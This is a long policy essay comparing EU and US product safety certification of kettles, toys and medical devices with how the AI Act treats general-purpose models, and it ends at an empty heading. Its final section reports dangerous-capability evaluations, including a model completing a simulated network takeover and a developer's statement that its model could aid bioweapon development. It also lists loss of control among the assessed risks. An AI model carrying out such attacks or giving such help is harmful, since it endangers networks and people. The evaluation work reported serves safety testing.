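# What consumer product safety certification can offer general-purpose AI

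## How products are certified as safe, and why general-purpose AI is a hard case

Product safety certification is the process of showing, before a product goes on sale, that it meets the safety rules of the market where it will be sold. For an electric kettle or a pacemaker, this involves legal requirements, technical standards, tests and signed documents. It continues after the sale with inspections, accident reports and sometimes a recall. Manufacturers do much of the work themselves, private laboratories and assessors do some, and public authorities do less than shoppers tend to assume.

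In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, a law that applies much of this system to artificial intelligence. Software with a defined purpose, such as a program that sorts job applications, comes under rules close to those for lifts and toys. The Act also covers general-purpose AI models, but without most of the certification process. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies build them into their own products. Whether the certification process could work for them is an open question.

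### A kettle on its way to market

Suppose a company wants to sell a new mains-powered kettle in the EU. The main safety law is the Low Voltage Directive, which applies to electrical equipment running on 50 to 1,000 volts of alternating current. The directive sets essential requirements, meaning safety results such as protection from electric shock and dangerous heat. It lets the company decide how to achieve them, so it doesn't specify wire gauges or a maximum handle temperature.

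To meet the legal requirements, the company will almost certainly follow a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the European Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. The standard for kettles is part of the EN 60335 series on household appliances and includes tests for mishaps like switching the kettle on empty. Following it is voluntary, but a company that does so gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities must accept that the kettle meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. A company that doesn't follow the standard has to show for itself that the kettle meets all the requirements.

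The next step is conformity assessment, the procedure that establishes whether the kettle meets its requirements. The maker can do this alone. Many companies pay a laboratory to run the tests, but the directive does not require this. For riskier products, such as pacemakers, the law requires an outside assessment by a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a member state has designated for this work.

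The company puts its drawings, risk analysis and test reports into a technical file, which it must keep for ten years. It signs a declaration of conformity, taking legal responsibility for the product, and puts the CE marking on the kettle. It can then sell the kettle in all 27 EU member states, none of which may demand further safety approval.

The kettle can get this far without any public official having seen it. Afterwards, market surveillance authorities in each member state take products from shops and warehouses, ask for the technical file and run their own tests. If the kettle turns out to be dangerous, they can order the company to correct it, withdraw it (stop further supply) or recall it (get back the ones customers already have). They alert authorities in the other countries through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid warning system.

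A CE marking is the manufacturer's own statement, although many people believe it means a public body has tested and approved the product. If a notified body supervises production, its four-digit number appears next to the letters, but a notified body is not a government department. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, by the American law professors Kaminski and Selbst, describes the philosophy behind this approach, which is that manufacturers are best placed to assess their design and production process because they know both in detail. For medicines, by contrast, EU law requires a public authority to assess a drug before anyone may sell it.

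A system that trusts makers this far depends heavily on its inspectors, but they check only a small share of products. Ashton, in *European product act*, a 2026 briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, or roughly 46,000 across the EU. That year, 4.6 billion low-value parcels arrived from outside the EU. Customs officers checked 82 of every million imports, down from 203 two years earlier. In 2025, authorities issued 4,671 Safety Gate alerts, 11% of them for electrical appliances and equipment. Inspectors also checked toys and small electronic devices on four large online marketplaces in spring 2025 and found that 55% broke at least one rule. Laboratories found 84% of the products they tested dangerous.

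Inspectors had picked those goods because they looked risky, so the last two numbers don't represent typical products. The 121% rise in alerts since 2022 is also hard to interpret, because it could reflect worse products or more active authorities. Still, with so few checks, a false declaration has a decent chance of going unnoticed.

European institutions mostly blame enforcement rather than the design of the rules. In *A new legislative framework for products* (2025), a resolution passed by 505 votes to 62, the European Parliament said the EU's common approach had made product law more consistent and effective, and asked for an update. The Commission was by then under pressure over cheap imports. Its draft law included liability for online marketplaces, a surveillance fee and centralised enforcement, according to Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products*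 (2026).

### Where the template came from

The process for bringing a kettle to market dates back to a 1985 policy called the New Approach. Until then, the European Community had tried to write technical specifications into its laws product by product, and governments could spend years agreeing on a single one. Under the New Approach, legislators set only essential requirements and left the engineering to standards bodies. Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, argue that this helped make possible the Single European Act of 1986, the treaty that set out to complete the single market. The New Approach was at least as much a trade policy as a safety policy. It appealed to governments because a kettle that was legal in one member state would also be legal in the others.

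In 2008 the EU consolidated the results into the New Legislative Framework (NLF), a common template for product safety laws. As Ashton explains, it began as two acts. A decision provides standard clauses for use in each product law, including a set of assessment procedures to choose from. A regulation governs accreditation, the public control of the bodies that do the assessing. It also covered market surveillance until 2019, when the EU adopted a separate regulation on that subject. Companies therefore certify a kettle under the Low Voltage Directive, which legislators redrafted in 2014 to match the template, rather than under the NLF itself. The laws on toys and lifts follow the same pattern.

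The United States has no such template. Its best-known safety mark for appliances comes from UL (Underwriters Laboratories), a private testing organisation that dates from 1894. No federal law requires the mark on a household kettle, but retailers and insurers often insist on one. UL tests samples and continues to inspect the factory, so an American kettle with a UL mark may well have had more outside scrutiny than a European one with a CE marking. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal agency, can set mandatory standards and seek recalls. It does not approve ordinary products before sale, although children's products must pass tests at a laboratory it accepts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), by contrast, must approve the riskiest medical devices before they are sold. Many devices of moderate risk need its clearance, which it usually gives because they are substantially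 equivalent to something already on the market.

### The two halves of the AI Act

Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls the AI Act product safety legislation "at heart". That describes the Commission's draft of April 2021 very well, but the finished law is more of a hybrid because of a distinction between models and systems.

Under the Act, an AI model is a component. It becomes an AI system when someone adds the other parts a working product needs, at least a user interface. A talking toy and a symptom checker are two systems that may run on the same model. The Act has one set of rules for systems and a separate chapter for general-purpose models.

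The Act places heavy duties on AI systems that it classes as high-risk. A system can be classed this way because it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that already needs outside assessment under the law for that product, as much medical software does. It can also be classed as high-risk because its purpose appears on a list covering eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and policing. In both cases, the European Commission explains, the classification depends on the system's intended purpose, in line with existing product safety law.

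The next steps are similar to those a kettle manufacturer follows. The provider, the Act's counterpart of the manufacturer, must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep documentation and logs, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Harmonised standards are to supply the details, and meeting them gives a presumption of conformity. The provider then puts the system through conformity assessment and applies the CE marking, and market surveillance authorities monitor it afterwards.

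The 2021 draft did not include general-purpose models. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, lawmakers had a bill for all of AI that offered little on the kind everyone was now discussing. According to Kaminski and Selbst, lawmakers inserted new provisions rather than rebuild the bill. These provisions imitated some of the bill's concepts but relied on different institutions and means of enforcement.

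Under that chapter, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, pass information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of more capable models, classed as models with systemic risk, must also evaluate them, test them adversarially, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that a model is in this class when its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Supervision falls to the AI Office, part of the Commission, rather than to national authorities. At the level of the model, there is no conformity assessment, CE marking or role for a notified body.

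The same model can fall under different rules depending on the product it is in. In a program that ranks job applicants, it is part of a high-risk system, which has to go through the cycle. The same is true in medical software that needs a notified body. In a general chatbot, where most people encounter it, the model is part of what the Act calls a general-purpose AI system, and Kaminski and Selbst note that such systems have no assigned place in the Act's risk tiers. The provider has transparency duties, such as telling users that they are dealing with a machine, but neither the model nor the chatbot needs a conformity assessment as long as nobody offers the chatbot for a high-risk purpose.

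Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The main high-risk duties were also due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force and postponed them, largely because the standards were late. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The same regulation moved machinery out of the group of products to which the Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. At the end of 2026, providers of general-purpose models therefore already have enforceable duties, but the main high-risk duties, which resemble the product safety rules for kettles, have yet to take effect.

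### Whether AI belongs under product law

The case for treating AI as a product is largely practical. Europe already has the standards bodies, assessors and inspectors, and companies that make medical devices or toys know the process. A single set of rules also keeps 27 countries from writing their own. Smuha describes this as one of the two main reasons for the Act, along with closing gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. The approach is also flexible, because the law sets the required result and lets people closer to the technology decide how to achieve it, which is attractive when the technology changes every few months.

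Kaminski and Selbst think product safety law is a bad fit for AI. In their view, the Act treats AI systems like elevators or children's toys, when many of them are closer to bureaucratic procedures for making decisions about people. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That definition works tolerably for burns and shocks, but it suits fundamental rights less well, because whether someone has violated a right under EU law does not normally depend on how much measurable damage followed. They also think the tools of product law imply a tolerance for some harm, since a recall, for example, happens after something has already gone wrong.

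Their other complaints concern institutions. Outside assessors check most systems that threaten physical safety, but most systems that threaten rights are certified by their own providers. Supervision often falls to bodies with little background in rights. Early plans gave a central role to the transport and communications agency in Finland and to the cybersecurity agency in Italy. A person wronged by a system can complain to the authority, but the Act does not give them a right to sue the provider.

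Micklitz and Sartor argue that the Act privatises both law-making and enforcement, because standards bodies write many of the rules that matter in practice and companies assess their own compliance. They add that the Act ties compliance to the "generally acknowledged state of the art", the least demanding of three levels that lawyers traditionally distinguish. A stricter law could have tied compliance to the state of science.

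Some of this criticism can be answered. Kaminski and Selbst concede that data protection law and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights still apply, which partly justifies a product law that concentrates on risk. But they overstate their case when they write that the EU has no harmonised product liability law to support the Act. The EU has had a product liability directive since 1985. Recital 9 of the Act expressly preserves claims under that directive, and its 2024 successor counts software as a product.

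The objection about rights is strongest for a system that rejects job applicants or prices insurance. It is weaker for a symptom checker that misses a heart attack, where the harm is physical and countable, much as it would be with a faulty thermometer. General-purpose models raise a problem even before the question of which harms to count. Kaminski and Selbst observe that the Act's core assumes one party develops an AI system and another uses it for a particular purpose, and that this assumption fails when the purpose is open-ended.

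### What certification takes for granted

A kettle is made to boil water, so its maker can state that use in the instructions and design the tests around it. The maker also has to account for people who will use it in other ways, such as heating soup, but the list of likely misuses is short. The provider of a general-purpose model has no such list, because the same model can draft contracts, explain homework and write code, and people other than the provider think of most of its uses.

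A kettle sold in a shop is, for practical purposes, the same as the one that was tested, and it will still be the same next year. Product law relies heavily on this. The Commission's 2022 evaluation of the NLF, which Ashton summarises, found that the framework concentrates on when a product first reaches the market, and that this already causes difficulty with repaired and recycled goods. AI providers revise their models after release, and other companies then retrain them for their own purposes. A company that substantially modifies a system for a high-risk use can itself become a provider.

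Testers can measure what makes a kettle dangerous, such as leakage current in milliamperes and handle temperature in degrees, and compare the results with the limits in a standard. The systemic risks that the European Commission identifies for the most advanced AI models include help with chemical or biological attacks, large-scale cyberattacks and escape from human control. A tester can measure whether a model answers a set of questions about pathogens, but it is much harder to estimate from that score how likely someone is to come to harm, because that depends on who is asking and what other obstacles they face.

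Finally, a recall requires the company to be able to reach the product. This is laborious with kettles, because the maker rarely knows who bought them and some owners never respond. A provider that runs a model on its own servers can cut off every user within hours. But some developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download. These developers can take down the original, but they cannot retrieve the copies already on other people's machines.

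## Intended purpose: setting safety requirements when the uses are open

The safety rules for a product depend on its intended purpose, which EU law mostly lets the manufacturer define. This is the use for which the manufacturer supplies the product, as stated in the instructions, marketing and technical documentation. The manufacturer designs and tests for that use and for reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning other uses that ordinary human behaviour makes likely. Both ideas are hard to apply to a general-purpose model because its developer offers it for almost any use.

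The safety requirements for medical software can depend heavily on its stated purpose. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 sorts devices into four risk classes, I, IIa, IIb and III, with more outside scrutiny for higher classes. Under Rule 11 in Annex VIII, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or in IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I, which the maker can usually certify alone.

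Suppose a company writes a program that reads a pulse from a wristband. The same code could fall into three regulatory categories, depending on what the company sells it for. If the company sells the program to joggers who want to pace their runs, it isn't a medical device. If the company sells it to clinics for following patients' heart rhythm, it is a class IIa device. If the company sells it as an alarm for people at risk of cardiac arrest, it is a class IIb device.

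Toy and appliance makers have less freedom to define the use. Under the EU's toy safety directive, a toy must be safe when children use it as intended or in a foreseeable way, "bearing in mind the behaviour of children". A maker can't excuse a loose plastic eye on a teddy bear by saying that children shouldn't chew it. Nor can it avoid the stricter rules for small children by labelling a cuddly toy "not for under-threes", because the directive forbids warnings that conflict with what the toy plainly is, and a soft toy made for cuddling counts as a toy for under-threes.

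The EN 60335 standards for appliances cover both normal operation and abnormal operation, in which testers jam a motor or disable a thermostat. Many things can go wrong with an appliance, but they lead to a few kinds of harm, mainly shock, fire, burns and injury from moving parts.

### Wellness chatbots and the narrowed purpose

When the rules depend on the purpose a maker states, the maker has a reason to word that statement carefully. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between two makers of equipment that records electrical activity in the brain. Brain Products argued that BioSemi's system needed medical certification, and BioSemi replied that the system was not for medical use. The court held that such equipment is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which is reasonable for laboratory equipment. The Medical Device Regulation's recitals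 apply the same idea to software. General-purpose software is not a medical device even when a hospital uses it, and neither is software for lifestyle and well-being.

A company can therefore build a chatbot around therapeutic techniques, describe it as a wellness companion and stay outside medical device law. American law allows much the same. In 2016 Congress removed software for encouraging a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device, provided it is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a guidance document dated 6 January that replaced a 2019 version, states that the agency does not intend to examine low-risk products intended only for general wellness. This policy covers a program that tracks sleep, work and exercise, which "may help living well with anxiety", but not a product claiming that it "helps treat an anxiety disorder".

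The FDA devised the low-risk condition with physical products in mind, so it may not be much of a safeguard here. A product fails the condition if it pierces the skin, is an implant, or involves an intervention or technology that may endanger people without specific controls. The last criterion is broad enough to include a chatbot that talks to suicidal users, but the FDA's examples are sunlamps, implants, lasers, a nerve stimulator and a product that needs a blood sample. The FDA also warns in the guidance that a product's inclusion in the policy doesn't show that the product is safe or effective.

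The law firm Foley, in *Digital Health Policy*, interprets the 2026 version as a relaxation, but FDA staff told manufacturers that the basic principles were unchanged. The FDA's treatment of blood pressure products supports Foley's interpretation. According to *FDA's 2026 Guidance on General Wellness Devices*, by the law firm Troutman, the FDA announced in September 2025 that blood pressure measuring devices did not qualify as wellness products. Four months later it said that some could, depending on their intended use.

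People use chatbots for mental health advice whether or not anyone has certified them for it. GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing of 20 November 2026 from the US Congress's audit office, reports that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 sought such advice from a chatbot in 2025. The FDA had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care when the briefing was published. Experts GAO consulted warned that wellness claims can lead users to expect care comparable to a professional's.

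A government spokesperson told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had by then authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI in them, but none that used generative AI. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer interviewed for the same article, said that most generative AI tools in the sector were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". A few companies have come closer. Limbic, which offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice, is in an FDA pilot that lets participants collect real-world data without prior authorisation.

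The FDA is still working out its policy. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, with comments due by 19 October (FDA, 2026). *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that hundreds arrived. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* explains that the paper is not draft guidance and proposes no change of policy. The paper does acknowledge that a generative AI device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, MedTech Dive reports. The agency is therefore considering a test of competence before sale, loosely inspired by how the medical profession evaluates and credentials clinicians, according to *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The paper would rank risk by what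 the software does and what happens if someone relies on a wrong output, which is close to the logic of Rule 11. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026) finds no sign of a separate standard of evidence for generative AI. The FDA also lists guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices among the documents it is preparing.

All of this would mainly help companies that already accept that they make medical devices. US rules let the FDA infer a product's intended use from its maker's claims, its design and the circumstances of its sale, so a disclaimer does not necessarily keep a product from counting as a medical device. But commercial chatbots are currently outside the agency's remit, according to MedTech Dive. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told the publication that he wants more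 oversight of chatbots and AI companions regardless of how companies market them.

### Three tests in the AI Act

The AI Act deals with open-ended use in three ways, only one of which relies on intended purpose as product law does.

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. Only if it is must the provider assess the risks of foreseeable misuse as well as those of the intended purpose. A provider that never offers its chatbot for screening job applicants doesn't have to study what happens when employers use it for that. Kaminski and Selbst point out that even if a system's purpose is on the high-risk list, its provider can keep it out of the high-risk class by deciding that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must document the decision and register the system, but no authority checks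 the decision beforehand.

An AI system inside a regulated product can be a safety component because its purpose is to prevent danger. The 2026 amendments give the provider more say over this, because the provider determines the system's purpose, according to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Features that serve only convenience or user assistance don't count. The amendments give the provider less say over a system whose failure would endanger health and safety, which is a safety component regardless of what the provider calls it.

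Article 75(2) of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose systems that people can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose. If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the Act's requirements, it must work with the AI Office to evaluate compliance. The article applies because of what a system can do, but the Act's high-risk requirements apply to high-risk systems, and a chatbot with no stated high-risk purpose arguably isn't one. The article doesn't make clear which requirements such a chatbot would have to meet.

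For models, the Act replaces purpose with a measure of capability, the threshold of 10^25 training operations. Developers commonly estimate a model's total as six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token (a fragment of text) in training. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, comes to

6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 1.02 × 10^25

and so just crosses the line. Kaminski and Selbst cite a count by the research group Epoch AI that found about 20 such models by May 2025. Developers have released more since.

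The provider can calculate the figure before release and cannot lower it by changing the marketing. But the figure is a crude proxy for capability, because better training methods get more capability out of the same computation. A later model may stay below the threshold and do more than an older one above it. It helps somewhat that the provider can argue that its model is an exception and that the Commission can designate smaller models. Even so, the threshold selects models without identifying the harm to look for. It is also of little use for a small model in a toy, because such a model could harm a child without being capable enough to help anyone build a weapon.

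The newest test comes from July 2026, when the European Union added two kinds of output to the AI Act's list of banned practices, with effect from 2 December: sexual or intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material. Selling a system for the purpose of making either is illegal. Article 5(1a)(a)(ii) extends the ban to systems sold for other purposes, such as ordinary image generators. It applies if the system's design, training or features make the output "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent the output, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct any misuse that users report.

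This resembles the test for a design defect in American product liability law. In *Larsen v. General Motors* (1968), a federal appeals court held that because crashes are foreseeable, even though carmakers don't intend them, a manufacturer must take reasonable care to design a car that doesn't make the injuries worse. Courts in many states now ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Article 5(1a) applies a similar test to safeguards, but an authority can act before anyone has been hurt. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

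The European Union's rules are less clear about how good the safeguards must be. The recitals mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its outputs and detecting abuse. They treat measures as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This is a weaker standard than the article's requirement to prevent the output "reliably". If people made a million attempts on a popular service, a filter that stopped 99% of them would still let 10,000 through. Regulators or courts will have to decide whether such a filter is adequate.

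### Other hazards that would fit

The test suits child sexual abuse material well. An examiner can recognise the harm in the output, repeat the request to see whether it recurs, and ask for it to be blocked without depriving anyone of a legitimate use. Intimate images of adults are harder to judge, because an examiner can't tell from a picture whether the person shown consented. Under the recitals, systems intended to make such images should therefore be distributed in a way that allows consent to be collected and demonstrated.

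A legislator could reasonably ban the sale of any system that foreseeably and reproducibly gives a novice workable instructions for making a nerve agent, unless it has adequate safeguards. Checking whether the instructions work would require specialists and some secrecy, but that wouldn't change the structure of the rule. The same kind of rule could cover a chatbot that describes suicide methods to someone who has just said they want to die, or a toy that talks to a child about sex. In both of these cases, a tester could write a script and run it many times.

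Working attack code is a more doubtful case, because security staff need much of the same code to test their own defences. Biased hiring shows up only across many applicants, and dependence on an AI companion may take months to develop, so neither appears in a single output. The test would also work poorly for wrong medical answers. Every system gives some, so they call for an accuracy requirement that considers how frequent and how serious the errors are.

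### The same model in three products

Suppose a developer trains a model above the 10^25 threshold and sells it as a plain chatbot. A toy company puts the model in a teddy bear, and a health company builds a symptom checker on it. The developer has the same duties for the model in all three cases, and the Act's bans apply to all three systems, but the other rules differ from one system to the next.

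| Sold as | Product safety law | Further AI Act duties for the system |
|---|---|---|
| Plain chatbot | No law of its own | Tell users that they are dealing with a machine |
| Teddy bear | Toy safety law, plus radio rules if it connects wirelessly | The same; high-risk duties from August 2028 only if the AI is a safety component and the toy needs outside assessment |
| Symptom checker | Medical Device Regulation, class IIa or higher | The same; high-risk duties from August 2028 |

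Suppose an adult types that their chest hurts and their left arm is numb. The maker of the symptom checker must have clinical evidence for how it handles this, and a notified body must have examined the maker's case. On a literal reading of Rule 11, the symptom checker may belong in class III, since a wrong answer could kill. The chatbot could give the same answer without having undergone any medical assessment, as long as its developer doesn't present it as a medical product.

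The bear is in between. If a four-year-old tells it that she has eaten some berries from the garden, its reply could seriously affect her health, and toy law's general duty to protect children's health arguably covers that reply. But the directive's detailed requirements concern hazards such as small parts, flammability and chemicals. A new toy regulation, which will apply from August 2030, also requires makers of digital toys to consider risks to children's mental health. The Act's high-risk rules may never apply to the bear, because toy makers who follow harmonised standards can often avoid outside assessment, although the Act isn't entirely clear about such cases.

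Under Article 75, the AI Office supervises the chatbot because one company developed both the model and the system, while national authorities supervise the bear and the symptom checker. The rules also leave some harms uncovered. No rule currently clearly requires any of the three companies to test, before release, whether a lonely user is worse off after months of conversation. The developer must assess systemic risks, but those are large-scale harms. The Act also bans systems that exploit people's age or disability in ways that cause significant harm, but an authority would normally discover a violation only after release.

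### Whether foreseeable misuse has a limit

A critic could fairly object that foreseeable misuse means very little for a general-purpose model, because people will try nearly everything and so every misuse is in some sense foreseeable. Providers could not guard against all of it, and if they were required to guard against some unspecified part, they would not know which part. Appliance makers can meet a duty to guard against foreseeable misuse because the many ways people misuse a kettle lead to the same few injuries.

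Even when a product's uses are open, a legislator can list the injuries to be prevented. Appliance standards already work somewhat like this, and so does Article 5(1a), which names the forbidden output and applies to image generators of every kind. Similarly, the Code of Practice for general-purpose models names four risks that every signatory with a systemic-risk model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A provider can test for these even if it can't foresee most of the model's uses.

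A list of this kind works for severe harms that someone has anticipated, but it can be slow to change. Kaminski and Selbst note that the banned practices are in the text of the Act, so adding one normally takes the full legislative process. "Nudification" apps, for example, were already widespread when the EU banned them. Many of the harms ordinary users face, such as poor medical advice, are also too common and varied for a list of bans, so the law will probably continue to regulate them by purpose.

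In that case it matters who decides what the purpose is. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer goods that lack a law of their own, already includes products that consumers are likely to use "even if not intended for them". Lawyers disagree about whether it covers software sold without a physical item, but legislators could adopt the same idea for chatbots. A kettle maker has to guess how people use its kettles, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can find out, within the limits of privacy law, how many of its users ask about chest pain or suicide. If a large share do, the company should probably not be able to rule out a medical purpose with a line in its terms of service.

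## Test methods: what a pass means for an appliance, a toy and a model

If one kettle passes a safety test, its maker can usually rely on the result for every kettle of the same design. AI developers and government institutes also test models at length, but a good result is much less useful for predicting what will happen after release.

### Testing a kettle

The general part of the 60335 series includes two tests for the risk of electric shock. One measures leakage current, the small current that could pass through someone touching the outside of the appliance. The other, the electric strength test, applies a voltage far above normal to check whether the insulation withstands it. Standards Malaysia's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2005) reproduces both procedures from the international standard as it stood in 2004.

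The tester runs the kettle at 1.15 times its rated power (2,530 watts for a 2,200-watt kettle) for as long as the harshest normal use would last. With the kettle still on, the tester presses a hand-sized piece of metal foil against the plastic surfaces, connects the foil to any exposed metal and measures the current between these parts and the mains. The limit is 0.75 milliamperes (mA) for a portable appliance with earthed metal parts, and 0.25 mA for one that relies on double insulation. The tester then disconnects the kettle and immediately applies 1,000 volts to basic insulation, or 3,000 volts to reinforced insulation, for one minute.

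The tester then fills the kettle to the top with slightly salty water, pours in at least another quarter of a litre over a minute, and repeats the strength test. The kettle stands for a day, then spends 48 hours in a cabinet at about 93% humidity, and the tester measures leakage and strength again. To test abnormal operation, the tester restricts the escape of heat, raises the power to 1.24 times the rating, and short-circuits the control that limits the temperature. The tester simulates only one fault at a time unless the standard specifies otherwise.

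A separate part of the series adapts some of these steps for kettles. The 2023 European edition also changes the clauses on leakage and strength, according to iTeh Standards' *EN IEC 60335-1:2023/A11:2023* (2023), so some of today's figures may differ.

### Testing a toy

The main choking test for toys uses a small hollow cylinder. A toy for children under three fails if it, or any piece of it, fits completely inside the cylinder in any orientation without being squeezed, according to the Belgian laboratory Centexbel. In the Government of Canada's *Toys Regulations* (2011), the cylinder is 31.7 mm wide and has a sloping base, so its depth ranges from 25.4 to 57.1 mm. CPSC's *Small Parts* explains that the American cylinder approximates the fully expanded throat of a child under three. The European standard EN 71-1 uses the same principle.

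A toy too big for the cylinder still has to survive rough treatment. Under the American procedure in eCFR's *Size requirements and test procedure*, the tester puts the toy through "use and abuse" tests and then places any pieces that come off, except paper, fabric, string and similar materials, into the cylinder. SGS's *International safety standards reference guide for toys & premiums* (2026) lists the European equivalents. The tester drops the toy five times from 85 cm, twists its parts, squeezes it, drops a 1 kg weight on it from 10 cm, and pulls on any part larger than 6 mm with a force of 90 newtons, roughly the weight of 9 kg.

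American testers drop toys for the youngest babies ten times from 1.37 m, but pull on their parts with only 44.5 newtons. A teddy bear could therefore pass in the United States and fail in Europe, or the reverse, because the authorities assume different things about how babies treat toys. Some choking hazards also don't fit in the cylinder. American rules require a warning on balls up to 44 mm across, many of which are too wide for it.

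### Testing a heart alarm

Medical devices have their own electrical and mechanical tests, but much of the safety case rests on ISO 14971, the international standard for managing their risks. The standard has no equivalent of the 0.75 mA limit, so the manufacturer decides what level of risk is acceptable, and must justify that decision and then show that the device meets that level.

The maker of the wristband alarm for people at risk of cardiac arrest lists possible faults, such as a loose strap or a flat battery, and estimates how likely each is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. If one user in 100 has a cardiac arrest in a given year, and the alarm misses one arrest in 50, then one user in 5,000 will have an arrest that the alarm misses that year. If that risk exceeds the maker's own criteria, the maker has to reduce it. It should try a safer design first, then a protective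 measure, such as a warning when the sensor loses contact with the skin, and rely on instructions only after that. The maker then assesses the remaining risk, including any new risks from the changes, and keeps collecting data once the alarm is on sale.

The estimate of one missed arrest in 50 needs evidence, and EU law requires clinical evidence for medical devices. Suppose the alarm detected 98 of 100 arrests in a study. The 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 93% to 99.8%, so it could be missing one arrest in 14. The patients in the study also have to resemble the people who will buy the alarm. If they were all lying still in hospital beds, the study provides little evidence of how well the alarm works for someone out jogging.

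### Why one kettle is enough

A laboratory can run most of the appliance tests on a single kettle. One kettle is almost useless as a statistical sample, since a design that failed 95% of the time would still pass one trial in 20. The result still applies to other kettles for physical reasons. Engineers know how heat, moisture and voltage break down insulation, and insulation that withstands 1,000 volts while hot has a wide safety margin at 230 volts.

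The test conditions are also close to the worst the kettle is likely to meet. The limit leaves a margin, since the safety switches that protect people from shock in many homes trip at 30 mA, 40 times the kettle's limit. The factory then makes every other kettle from the same parts, and an annex to the standard describes quick routine tests for kettles coming off the line.

A pass still has limits. According to *IEC 60335-1:2020* (2020), a summary from IECEE, which runs the international certification scheme for electrical equipment, the standard generally doesn't take into account people, including children, whose physical, sensory or mental abilities keep them from using an appliance safely. Alarm makers can rely less on physics and depend more on how well they chose their patients. Testers of general-purpose models have almost nothing equivalent to physics to rely on.

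### Testing a model for a dangerous capability

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones to measure how well models can carry out a cyberattack. The attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the Anthropic model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

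Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model succeeded six times in ten, which is compatible with 26% to 88%. These ranges overlap so much that the two scores alone don't establish an improvement. Better evidence comes from a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version never completed and the later one completed three times in ten.

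A single success proves that the model can complete the task, but a failure proves much less, because performance was still rising at 100 million tokens and AISI never reached the equivalent of a kettle at maximum load. In other respects the simulation was too easy. It had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The kettle test is deliberately harsh, whereas this test was harsher than real life in some ways and milder in others.

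AISI's shorter cyber tasks are a problem for a different reason, because they are almost too easy for the best models. Only six of the tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate how long a task the models can handle.

There is also no agreed number at which a capability becomes unacceptable. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, one way for a model to reach the company's "Critical" level is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. Somebody has to decide how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra had reached the level, then released it in September 2026 with stronger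 safeguards. A dangerous capability also differs from a defect such as leaking current because customers may want it. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that the same abilities could help a researcher develop a treatment.

### Testing the safeguards

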